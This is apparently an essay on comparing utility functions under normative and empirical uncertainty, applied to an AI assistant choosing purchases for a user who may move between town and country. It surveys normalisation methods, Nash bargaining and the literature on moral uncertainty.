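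One person's preferences could have the same structure. Suppose that in town the user cares about the total enjoyment of their evenings out over a year, and in the country about the average enjoyment per evening. One unit of average enjoyment counts as one unit of total enjoyment if we equate the two functions for a year with a single evening out, and as 100 units if we equate them for a year with 100 evenings. The assistant has a reason to use the number of evenings its user normally has, whereas MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord doubt that there is any non-arbitrary population size at which to equate the moral theories.

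### Where environments differ from theories

A complete moral theory ranks every option in every situation, so any two complete theories rank the same options. But two environments may have no outcomes in common. For example, the outcomes in a town might be a concert (utility 10) and a film (4), while those in the country might be a good harvest (6) and a poor one (1).

We can restore a common set by treating the assistant's policies as the options, as Armstrong does in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. If the assistant spends the month's money on tickets, the user gets the concert in town or the poor harvest in the country. If it spends the money on seeds, the user gets the film or the good harvest. Both functions now rank the same two policies, and with even odds the tickets are better when λ is below 1.2. Having the same policies is enough for statistical normalisation, but it doesn't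 supply an anchor, because a policy available in both environments can have very different results in each.

Policies can also change which environment the user ends up in. Buying a bicycle might make a move to the country more likely, but it can't make utilitarianism more likely to be true. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explicitly assume that a person's confidence in the theories doesn't depend on which option they choose. Under that assumption, where each theory puts its zero doesn't affect the ranking of options, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord leave level comparisons out of their book. An assistant that can influence where its user lives needs level comparisons, so this part of the literature is of little use to it.

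The probabilities are also of different kinds. Whether the user moves to the country is an empirical question that an employer can settle by a public draw, and everybody knows the answer after the move, but no draw can decide whether utilitarianism is true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use this point to argue against measuring choice-worthiness by how blameworthy an action is. Putting degrees of blame on a scale would require lotteries between theories, but the objective chance that a theory is true can only be 0 or 1. The assistant, however, can ask its user about lotteries between environments, and the answers determine λ.

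The user can also live in both places and compare them. Moral theories have no equivalent of this, though a person who is unsure between theories can sometimes compare them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe Abel, who doesn't know whether what matters is pleasure, artistic and scientific accomplishment, or both. He is certain how the two would trade off if both mattered, and he uses that trade-off to compare the pleasure-only theory with the accomplishment-only theory. In his units, the best option is worth 100 on the first theory and 200 on the second. Range normalisation would make both 100, contradicting the only comparison he is sure of. A user with settled preferences between town life and country life is in the same position.

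Beth has the same uncertainty as Abel, but she is certain that pleasure and accomplishment couldn't be weighed against each other even if both mattered. Range normalisation gives her an exchange rate anyway. If a user says that town life and country life can't be compared, a rate of 10 from the two columns doesn't show that the user is wrong.

Normalisation can also distort a simple change in what someone cares about. Suppose that in town the user cares about books but not gardens. In the country, they care about books just as much and have also come to love gardening. The options are nothing, a book, or a book and a garden.

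| Option | Town | Country | Town, range 1 | Country, range 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Book | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Book and garden | 10 | 50 | 1 | 1 |

After range normalisation, a book is worth only a fifth as much in the country as in town. The numbers follow an example from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord that compares a utilitarianism counting only humans with one that also counts animals. Normalising makes a human life worth less on the second theory, although that theory only adds animals. Any method based only on the shape of the functions has this problem, because the shape doesn't show that the book is the same good in both places.

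Range normalisation also causes trouble in the opposite case, when someone stops valuing things. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine a man called Meursault who gradually stops believing that anything has value, starting with art and ending with his own happiness. Under range normalisation, whatever he still values becomes more important each time he gives something up, until he values nothing and everything drops to zero. An assistant could make this mistake with a user who becomes depressed after moving and loses interest in one thing after another. It would treat the last remaining interest as though the user cared about it as much as they once cared about everything.

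Finally, people can misreport their preferences, which matters when choosing between normalising over one decision (narrow) and over many (broad). MacAskill and Ord preferred broad normalisation in their paper with Cotton-Barratt, but in their book with Bykvist they tentatively prefer narrow, partly because it is easier to use. Under narrow methods, a third option can change how two others rank. This encourages tactical voting in elections, but a person who misstates a moral theory's ranking only deceives themselves. That defence of narrow normalisation doesn't carry over to an assistant, because its user could gain by hiding that they like the garden plot.

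### Do environments deserve an equal say?

Lockhart defended his rule as "a principle of fair competition among moral theories". He compared it to an election, which counts every vote equally however strongly the voters feel. Sepielli replied that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If little is at stake on some theory, the calculation should reflect that.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes that normalising might serve: describing how much is really at stake on each theory, deliberately departing from the true comparison to prevent one theory from dominating, and supplying a scale where there is no true comparison. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say is relevant to the first purpose, but think it has some relevance to the other two. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend equal say only for the third.

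Equal say is often plainly wrong for one person's environments. Suppose an assistant has room in the luggage for either a swimsuit or a warm coat, and its user is equally likely to end up at a hotel pool or on a mountain in a storm. With only these two options, every method in the last two sections gives a tie. But the user might die without the coat, so nobody would think the pool deserves as much influence as the mountain, and the user can say that the mountain matters more.

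The second purpose applies only if someone could be treated unfairly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are strong enough to outweigh everyone else's. A society might reasonably limit that person's influence because the others have claims too. If we think of the user's town self and country self as two people, the country self may have a similar claim, particularly if the town self gives the instructions and the country self has to live with the results. On the more ordinary view, one person will enjoy or suffer whatever happens, and nobody is wronged when a purchase favours the place where more is at stake.

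That leaves the third purpose. If there is no fact about how the user's town and country preferences compare, it is meaningless to object that the country matters more. Giving both sets of preferences equal say then avoids favouring one for no reason, and stops the assistant from choosing whichever scale makes its own task easier.

Giving each function equal say should not replace comparisons that the assistant already has. Suppose the user might live in town, in a village or at the seaside, and the assistant knows the exchange rate between town and village but has none for the seaside. Normalising each function separately would overwrite the known rate. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord solve this problem for moral theories by first putting the comparable ones on their common scale and then applying a single multiplier to the whole group. The assistant could do the same with town and village.

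The best argument for equal say concerns improbable environments with very large numbers. Armstrong's example is "exponential utilitarianism", on which the value of a world is its average utility multiplied by two to the power of its population. With 10,000 people, the multiplier has more than 3,000 digits, so the theory will determine what someone does even if they think it has only a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of being right. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe someone who is 99.9999% confident in utilitarianism and puts the remaining 0.0001% on a view that lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If saving a life has the same value on both views, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

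In the purchase example, even if the chance of the country is only 0.1%, the bicycle is the better choice when λ is above 7,992. With variance normalisation, λ would be 7.12 and the assistant would ignore the country.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that we accept this kind of dominance when the uncertainty is empirical. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done extensive calculations, that possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. It would be absurd to conclude from this that destroying the planet would be less bad than it seemed. They add that acting on tiny probabilities of enormous value may still be a mistake, but that this is a problem for decision theory in general.

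This reply is even stronger for environments, because their probabilities are empirical. If there is a 0.1% chance that the user's car will break down in a blizzard, the assistant should probably pack a blanket. Under equal say, the blizzard would have no more influence than its probability, and the assistant would pack a second pair of sunglasses instead. But a large λ must come from evidence about the user. A λ of 10,000 could also come from a money anchor, if an extra dollar hardly affects anything in the country, and the assistant should not base the purchase on an accident of that kind. Equal say protects the user from such accidents but also ignores real emergencies, so it is most useful when the assistant has no evidence about the stakes.

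### Is there anything to compare?

James Hudson, Edward Gracely, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman hold that comparisons between theories are never possible. Hedden perhaps agrees, and John Broome thinks they are almost never possible. Their most general argument is that a theory consists only of a ranking of prospects. The ranking leaves the unit arbitrary, so it is meaningless to say that more is at stake on one theory than on another.

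Gustafsson and Torpman defend acting on the moral theory one finds most credible. The corresponding rule for the assistant is to do what is best in the most likely environment, which requires no exchange rate between utility functions. But the result depends on how we divide up the environments. If the chance of town is 40% and the chance of each of two similar villages is 30%, town is the most likely and the assistant buys the theatre subscription. If we count the villages as one environment, its chance is 60%, so the assistant buys the bicycle. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord raise the same objection to acting on the most credible moral theory.

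They also point out that people compare moral views all the time. It makes sense to say that Laura used to consider stealing from big corporations mildly wrong and now considers it outrageous. This example compares one person's views at two times, so it is close to the case of a user who has moved. The sceptics' argument has less force here, because a user may have preferences between environments as well as a ranking for each one, and the preferences between environments determine λ. The sceptics would be right about a user who has no such preferences, and Walasek and Brown suspect that people in general have none.

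MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think there is a universal scale. They describe a woman who gives extra moral weight to her family and friends, and then comes to believe that everyone's welfare matters equally. She could reach this view by giving her family and friends less weight than before, or by giving strangers more. Both changes lead to the same ranking of options, but more is at stake after the second. They conclude that options have an absolute amount of choice-worthiness, much as objects have mass. If every object doubled in mass, the ratios between masses would stay the same, but it seems that something would have changed.

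A user's tastes can change in the same two ways. Suppose they preferred the theatre to the cinema in town but like both equally in the country. They may now like the cinema more or the theatre less. Their choices in the country can't show which, though the user can probably say. Utility might have an absolute amount if it measures the intensity of someone's enjoyment, but not if it only summarises their choices.

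On a universal scale, λ would have a true value, but the assistant might still not know it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest spreading one's confidence over versions of a theory that differ only in how much is at stake. This helps with the user whose town and country answers gave different exchange rates, because the average of those rates depended on the choice of units. The assistant should average the rates in town units if it knows the size of the town function and is unsure about the country function, and in country units if the reverse is true.

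A third position is that we construct the comparisons from judgements about what to do. Ross suggested this, and Stefan Riedener and Broome have endorsed it. Suppose a person has 10% confidence in a theory that favours A and 90% in one that favours B. If choosing A is appropriate, the difference between A and B must be at least nine times as large on the first theory as on the second. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that this reverses the order of explanation. They argue that we judge that someone with 20% confidence in Singer's view should give money away because we already think much more is at stake if he is right.

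For environments, constructing the comparison means asking the user to choose between gambles with known odds. The objection is weaker here, because a utility function is meant to represent the person's preferences, and a considered choice between gambles is one of them. The user may still have reasons for the choice, and the assistant should ask about them if the answer seems strange.

*A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (Armstrong, 2017) tries to derive a comparison without any such judgements. It considers two functions over five strategies which, after rescaling, take the same five values (−1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5) in different orders. Armstrong treats them as a single function, with uncertainty about which strategy leads to which result. Someone unsure which function is right can then weight the two by their probabilities, even if these are unequal. In a comment, Cotton-Barratt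 suspected that Armstrong was "getting something for nothing". The rescaling seems to bring in an extra assumption, because the rescaled values would still match if everything mattered twice as much on one function.

Carr (2020), in *Normative uncertainty without theories*, tries to avoid comparing theories at all. She represents value *de dicto*, roughly as "whatever is in fact valuable", and generalises expected utility theory to value described this way. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, explains that a person using her method divides their confidence among hypotheses about value that don't amount to theories. He argues that comparisons between these hypotheses still need justification, though he thinks the method can be applied.

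An assistant could similarly ask how well each purchase would serve its user, whatever they turn out to want. It might give a 30% probability to the bicycle serving the user twice as well as the theatre subscription. It would then not need separate utility functions for town and country, but Aboodi's objection would still apply, because the user's choices within each environment can't justify the "twice".

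### Experiments with learning agents

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* reports an early attempt to build these ideas into a learning system. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it onto a track with one person. Their simple utilitarian theory assigns −1 to diverting the trolley and −X to doing nothing. Their deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so it assigns −1 to diverting the trolley and 0 to doing nothing.

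They compared two methods, variance voting and Nash voting. Variance voting is their version of the variance normalisation described earlier. In Nash voting, each theory has its own learned voter with a fixed budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The agent weights the votes by its confidence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total.

With Nash voting, the more credible theory won regardless of how many people were on the track, because each voter learned to spend its whole budget on its favourite action. When each episode contained two trolley problems and the voters didn't know what was at stake in the second, they saved some votes for it, and the number of people began to affect the outcome. With variance voting, the number of people affected the outcome in both versions.

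A second experiment added a compromise option. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it onto a track with two people, or do nothing. The scores were −1, −2 and −X on the utilitarian theory, and −4, −1 and 0 on the deontological one. Apart from minor artefacts, the agent never diverted the trolley under Nash voting, because that option scored highest on neither theory. Under variance voting, it diverted the trolley when it had similar confidence in both theories. An assistant that uses Nash voting might likewise never buy a bicycle that is its user's second choice in both town and country.

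Variance voting did worse when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, which scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one, but Nash voting was unaffected. Under variance voting, the agent never took this action, but its presence made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. For example, in a single decision with five people on the track and no doomsday action, the agent diverts the trolley if its confidence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding the doomsday action raises the standard deviation from 2 to 140 on the utilitarian theory, but only from 0.5 to 4.5 on the deontological one, so the agent needs 89% confidence in utilitarianism to divert the trolley.

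Ecoffet and Lehman also trained agents under many levels of confidence, so that a designer could change the levels later without retraining. This would be useful to an assistant, because a single email can change the chance of a move. But these worlds are tiny and the researchers wrote the scores by hand, so the experiments show how the two voting methods behave but not which gives morally better results. Ecoffet and Lehman don't claim that either method is best. They suggest that a common scale may be difficult rather than impossible to find, and that researchers could look for one by asking people what an agent should do when it is unsure between theories. Researchers would have to decide whom to ask about moral theories, while an assistant can ask its user.

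## Testing whether the decision depends on the scale

The methods in the earlier sections give exchange rates from 5 to 11.3 for the same user and purchase. Working out which method is right could take a long time, so the assistant should first check whether the choice of rate changes what to buy.

### The critical exchange rate

The assistant can start by ruling out dominated options, those for which another option is at least as good in both environments and better in one. As before, this leaves the bicycle and the theatre subscription. Removing the other three from the list used for normalising is a separate decision, because it changes the rates.

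An option can lose at every exchange rate even if no single alternative is better in both environments. Suppose the shop also sells a rail pass that scores 50 in town and 3 in the country. It beats the bicycle in town and the subscription in the country. But a coin toss between those two has expected utilities of 60 and 5, which is better than the pass in both places, so at every exchange rate either the bicycle or the subscription beats the pass. If the pass scored 70 and 7 instead, it would be the best purchase at any rate between 4.3 and 16.7. The assistant could then buy it without settling on an exact λ, and finding a compromise like this is sometimes easier than finding a better exchange rate.

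Without such a pass, the next step is to calculate the rate at which the decision changes and compare it with every rate the assistant could defend. If the two environments are equally likely, the decision changes at a rate of 8.

| λ | Where it comes from | Better purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Median deviation | Theatre subscription |
| 6 | Kettle and mattress; the user's answers in town | Theatre subscription |
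| 6.67 | Mean absolute difference | Theatre subscription |
| 7.12 | Variance | Theatre subscription |
| 8 | Min-mean | Tie |
| 9 | Kettle and mattress, if the mattress scores 55 in town | Bicycle |
| 10 | Range; the user's answers in the country | Bicycle |
| 11.3 | Mean-max | Bicycle |

If all the rates were on one side of 8, the assistant could make the purchase without resolving the theoretical dispute, but they fall on both sides. It shouldn't simply go with the majority, because six of the rates come from the same two columns of numbers and would change if the shop changed its stock. The rates based on evidence about the user deserve more weight, but they range from 6 to 10, so they don't settle the purchase either.

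The assistant might instead choose the purchase with the smaller largest possible loss. If λ is really 5, buying the bicycle leaves the user 15 town units worse off than buying the subscription. If λ is really 11.3, buying the subscription leaves the user 16.7 town units worse off than buying the bicycle. The rule therefore narrowly favours the bicycle. But if we convert each loss into country units at its own value of λ, the losses become 3 and 1.5 and the rule favours the subscription, so this rule needs a common scale too.

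The critical rate also depends on how likely each environment is.

| Chance of the country | Critical rate | Better purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | Theatre subscription at every rate in the list |
| 40% | 12 | Theatre subscription at every rate in the list |
| 50% | 8 | Depends on the rate |
| 60% | 5.3 | Bicycle, except at a rate of 5 |
| 67% | 4 | Bicycle at every rate in the list |

The rates lead to different decisions only when the chance of moving to the country is between about 41% and 62%. The assistant could therefore learn enough about the move to decide on the purchase without learning anything about λ.

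The evidence conflicts less about where the user should live, even though that decision requires a zero as well as a unit. The best town option is worth 100 town units. The best country option is worth 58 or 82 according to the anchors, 70 according to the user's answers in town, and 100 according to their answers in the country, so town is at least as good on every estimate.

A report of a comparison should show the user how much the result depends on the scale. For the purchase, the assistant could say that it has ruled out the radios and the garden plot at any exchange rate. If town and country are equally likely, the choice depends on whether having the subscription instead of the bicycle in town matters more to the user than having the bicycle instead of the subscription in the country. The user's answers favoured the subscription when they lived in town and the bicycle when they lived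 in the country, and the statistical methods give conflicting results. A chance of living in the country above 62% would settle the choice in favour of the bicycle, and a chance below 41% would settle it in favour of the subscription. The assistant should also state which options it counted and what each rate assumes, such as that a mattress is equally good everywhere. Reporting only the score of 55 to 45 that the answers given in town produce would leave out this information.

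### Ranking what every rate supports

Economists have a formal version of this test. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, objected that the literature had considered only two extremes, full comparability of people's welfare and none. He argued that we often make judgements that need something in between, and he developed a continuum of intermediate assumptions. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recalls Sen's example of the burning of Rome. We don't need a precise scale to say whether Nero gained more from the fire than all the other Romans lost.

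Sen's method uses a set of exchange rates instead of one, and ranks x above y only if x scores higher at every rate in the set. The ranking is complete if the set contains a single rate, but little more than dominance if it contains every positive rate.

The five purchases form ten pairs. Dominance ranks five of them, and the two radios are equally good. Accepting all rates from 5 to 11.3 also ranks the garden plot above each radio, because 10λ is greater than 20 whenever λ is above 2. The two remaining pairs, the subscription against the bicycle and against the garden plot, are unranked. Narrowing the set to rates from 6 to 9 would rank the subscription above the garden plot, but would still not settle the choice between the subscription and the bicycle.

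An unranked pair is different from a tie. If the subscription came with free programmes worth 1 more unit in town, that would break a tie, but here it would only raise the critical rate from 8 to 8.1. Treating unranked options as interchangeable can leave the user worse off. Suppose the assistant has bought the bicycle, swaps it for the subscription, and then swaps the subscription for the garden plot. It couldn't rank the two options in either swap, yet the user now has something worse than the bicycle at every exchange rate. The assistant can avoid this by remembering what it has given up, or by choosing one rate from the set and keeping to it.

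Pivato extends approximate comparison to one person whose mind changes, for instance through education or treatment for depression. He argues that people already compare themselves with their past selves, as when someone says they enjoy the piano more now than as a teenager. They also compare possible future selves, he argues, whenever they decide to change themselves. He suggests that people may judge accurately only among minds similar to their own, and shows how to combine these local comparisons into a larger system if they are consistent.

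A user who moved from town to a suburb and later to a village might be able to compare each place only with the next. If one suburban unit is worth 2 town units and one village unit is worth 3 suburban units, λ is 6. But errors in the two comparisons multiply. If each could be 20% too high or too low, λ could be anywhere from 3.8 to 8.6, a range that again includes the critical rate.

### When two options remain unranked

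The easiest response is to ask the user, and the question can be much narrower than "what is λ?" The assistant could ask which of the two things the user would want if a coin toss decided where they lived. It could also improve its weakest measurement. With the kettle and the mattress as anchors, the purchase depends on whether the mattress scores above 50 in town, so the assistant can ask whether, in town, the user would prefer the mattress to a coin toss between the theatre subscription and the garden plot. If the anchors are sound, a yes means the assistant should buy the bicycle.

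If the assistant can wait and buy after the move, that may be better still. The expected utility is then 50 + 5λ, because the user gets the best option wherever they live. The gain over the better of the two purchases now is 5λ or 40 town units, whichever is smaller. The lowest rate in the list is 5, so waiting gains at least 25 town units, and the assistant can weigh this against the drawbacks of the delay without knowing λ. Making a fully refundable purchase now offers nearly the same benefit.

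A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* recommended a similar policy for a person who is unsure between moral theories. The person could give each theory a share of their resources for now and leave most of the negotiation until they better understand how to combine the theories. The commenter thought we should judge methods of combining them by how well they work in the meantime, rather than by their elegance. This seems sensible for an assistant too, provided that its early choices don't use up what it would later need.

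Buying nothing is worse than buying either the bicycle or the subscription at every exchange rate. It is worth 0 in both places, which is less than the bicycle in both, less than the subscription in town, and no more than the subscription in the country. So buying nothing is not a safe default for an assistant that can't rank the subscription against the bicycle.

Which option counts as doing nothing can also be arbitrary. If last year's subscription renews automatically, an assistant that does nothing buys it again. If the assistant may act only when every rate favors the same option, it will renew the subscription whenever the rates disagree, simply because renewal is the default. Inaction is reasonable when acting would be hard to reverse, or when the assistant expects to learn something before a deadline. Otherwise it should pick one of the undominated options and tell the user that the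 choice was close.

### Bargaining without a common scale

Another approach is to treat the town and country functions as two people negotiating over what to buy. People can strike bargains without agreeing on a common unit of utility. In 1950 John Nash proposed settling such cases by choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. The outcome can be a lottery between options.

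Suppose the assistant buys the theatre subscription with probability t and the bicycle otherwise. The expected utility is 20 + 80t in town and 10(1 − t) in the country. If the disagreement point is 0 in both, the assistant maximises

(20 + 80t) × 10(1 − t) = 200(1 + 4t)(1 − t).

The derivative is 200(3 − 8t), so the best t is 0.375. The assistant buys the subscription with probability 37.5% and the bicycle with probability 62.5%. Multiplying the country column by 100 multiplies the whole product by 100 and leaves the best t unchanged, so the solution doesn't depend on the units.

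Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four axioms from which Nash derived the rule. Rescaling either side's utilities must not change the solution. No available outcome may be better than the solution for one side and at least as good for the other. Sides in identical positions must be treated the same. Removing an outcome that the rule would not have selected must make no difference. Refusing all comparison leads to dictatorship, which the rule avoids by judging every pair of options relative to another outcome, the disagreement point.

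*Intertheoretic utility comparison* classes the Nash solution as a "collective" normalisation, meaning that each function's scale depends on the other functions. Any outcome that can't be improved for one side without making the other worse off maximises some weighted sum of the utilities. For the 37.5% lottery, the weights correspond to λ = 8, where the subscription, the bicycle and every lottery between them tie. The Nash rule therefore adds a way to choose among the tied lotteries, which depends on the disagreement point.

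### What happens if there is no agreement

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies the Nash rule to moral theories and raises each theory's gain to the power of the person's confidence in that theory. The paper notes that the disagreement point is hard to identify, because theories don't literally bargain and there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. It considers several candidates, including the worst available result for each theory and the expected result of a random dictator, like the one in Armstrong's method. These candidates give different answers for the purchase.

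| Disagreement point | Town | Country | Chance of buying the subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of the five purchases | 0 | 0 | 37.5% |
| Random dictator, who would buy the garden plot for the country | 50 | 5 | 43.75% |
| Worse of the two undominated purchases | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| Bicycle already on order | 20 | 10 | 0% |

The arbitrary choice is now the disagreement point rather than the exchange rate. This is some progress if the disagreement point is a real fallback, such as an order that will go through unless the assistant cancels it, because the assistant can then look up the fallback's utility in each column. If there is no real fallback, the assistant is choosing a number that determines the result, much as it did when it chose a measure of spread.

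Options that nobody wants can also affect the bargain. The drum kit from an earlier example scores 0 in town and −10 in the country. Adding it to the list lowers the worst country result to −10 and raises the chance of buying the subscription from 37.5% to 87.5%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a similar case, in which a grant-maker receives a pointless proposal to inject rats with random chemicals. They think the proposal should not affect the choice among the serious applications, and recommend taking the worst result from undominated options only.

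They add that a person who maximises expected choice-worthiness can make the same repair by normalising over undominated options only, so neither approach has the advantage here. For the purchase, this gives λ = 8 and another tie.

### Bargaining compared with adding

Bargaining has the merit of not requiring a comparison of units between theories. Unlike acting on the most credible theory, it also gives the same answer if one theory is divided into two identical copies. It is good at finding compromises too, though this merit isn't unique to bargaining. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, options A, B and C score 1, 0.7 and 0 on one theory and 0, 0.7 and 1 on another. The Nash rule and adding up the scores both select B whenever the person's confidence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%.

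The Nash rule also gives less influence to improbable theories with enormous numbers. If the country has a 1% probability, the bicycle has the higher weighted sum once λ is above 792. With a disagreement point of 0, the Nash rule selects the subscription with a probability of about 99%, however large the country numbers are. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that this protection is incomplete, because a theory that would do terribly without an agreement has a weak bargaining position. If the disagreement point were −7,900 in town and 0 in the country, the Nash rule would select the bicycle for certain, even if the country had only a 1% probability.

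They consider it a serious fault that the result depends on how one groups decisions. Suppose Jenny is equally confident in utilitarianism and common-sense morality, and faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give money to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing one person and strongly favours giving to reduce extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly favours letting two die and slightly favours helping the homeless. If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, and her expected score is 0 on both theories. If she bargains over both together, she lets two die and gives to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 out of 10 on both theories.

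Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that maximising expected choice-worthiness has no direct equivalent of this problem. That is true with a fixed scale, but not with narrow normalisation, which would make each of Jenny's choices a tie when she considers it on its own.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans that person can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on both matters together, so she should. This limit is reasonable for a human, but an AI system might be able to decide on far longer plans. An upgrade to its planning ability could then change what it buys for a user whose preferences have stayed the same.

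Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choice-worthiness. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), is more favourable to bargaining. In the passage Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, it describes bargaining as neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend a version based on ownership. Each theory is assigned a share of the person's resources equal to the person's confidence in it, and the disagreement point is the result of spending each share as its theory recommends. Suppose one theory recommends spending money on fertility treatment and another, held with equal confidence, recommends spending it on contraception. The effects would cancel out, so the bargain is to buy mosquito nets, which are worthwhile under both theories.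 This method is better suited to dividing a budget than to choosing a single purchase. If the user is equally likely to live in either place, the town and country functions are each assigned half the money, and the spending departs from that split only when the change is better according to both functions.

### A lottery within one person

For things that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the person's confidence in it. The theories can make agreements before the draw. In the purchase, no agreement would benefit both sides, so the assistant would toss a fair coin between the subscription and the bicycle. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about randomising when a life is at stake, with one finding it plausible and another finding it "wildly unattractive". They also offer a version without randomness, in which the person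 takes whichever option is most likely to win the draw. With even odds, either purchase would then be permissible.

When two people want the same indivisible thing, a lottery is a familiar way to be fair because each gets a chance. Its benefit to a single user is less clear. At λ = 6, the subscription scores 50, the bicycle 40 and the 37.5% lottery 43.75. At λ = 10, the scores are 50, 60 and 56.25. The lottery never scores higher than both purchases. Before the draw, it reduces the largest expected loss from a wrong exchange rate, but afterwards the user has only one of the two and bears the whole loss if it was the wrong one.

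Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make a related objection. Many people who are torn between two charities want to split their donation. The Nash rule can recommend splitting, but it ranks giving half to each charity equal to tossing a coin for the whole amount. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that these people would be just as happy with the coin. A real compromise for the user would be half a season at the theatre and a cheaper bicycle, if both are available.

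A lottery makes more sense if the user's town self and country self have separate claims, because the draw is fair to whichever self loses. Otherwise, the user has no reason to want a 37.5% chance of one option and a 62.5% chance of the other. If the assistant has asked all the questions it can and must decide now, it could toss a coin to end the deliberation, and any odds would do.
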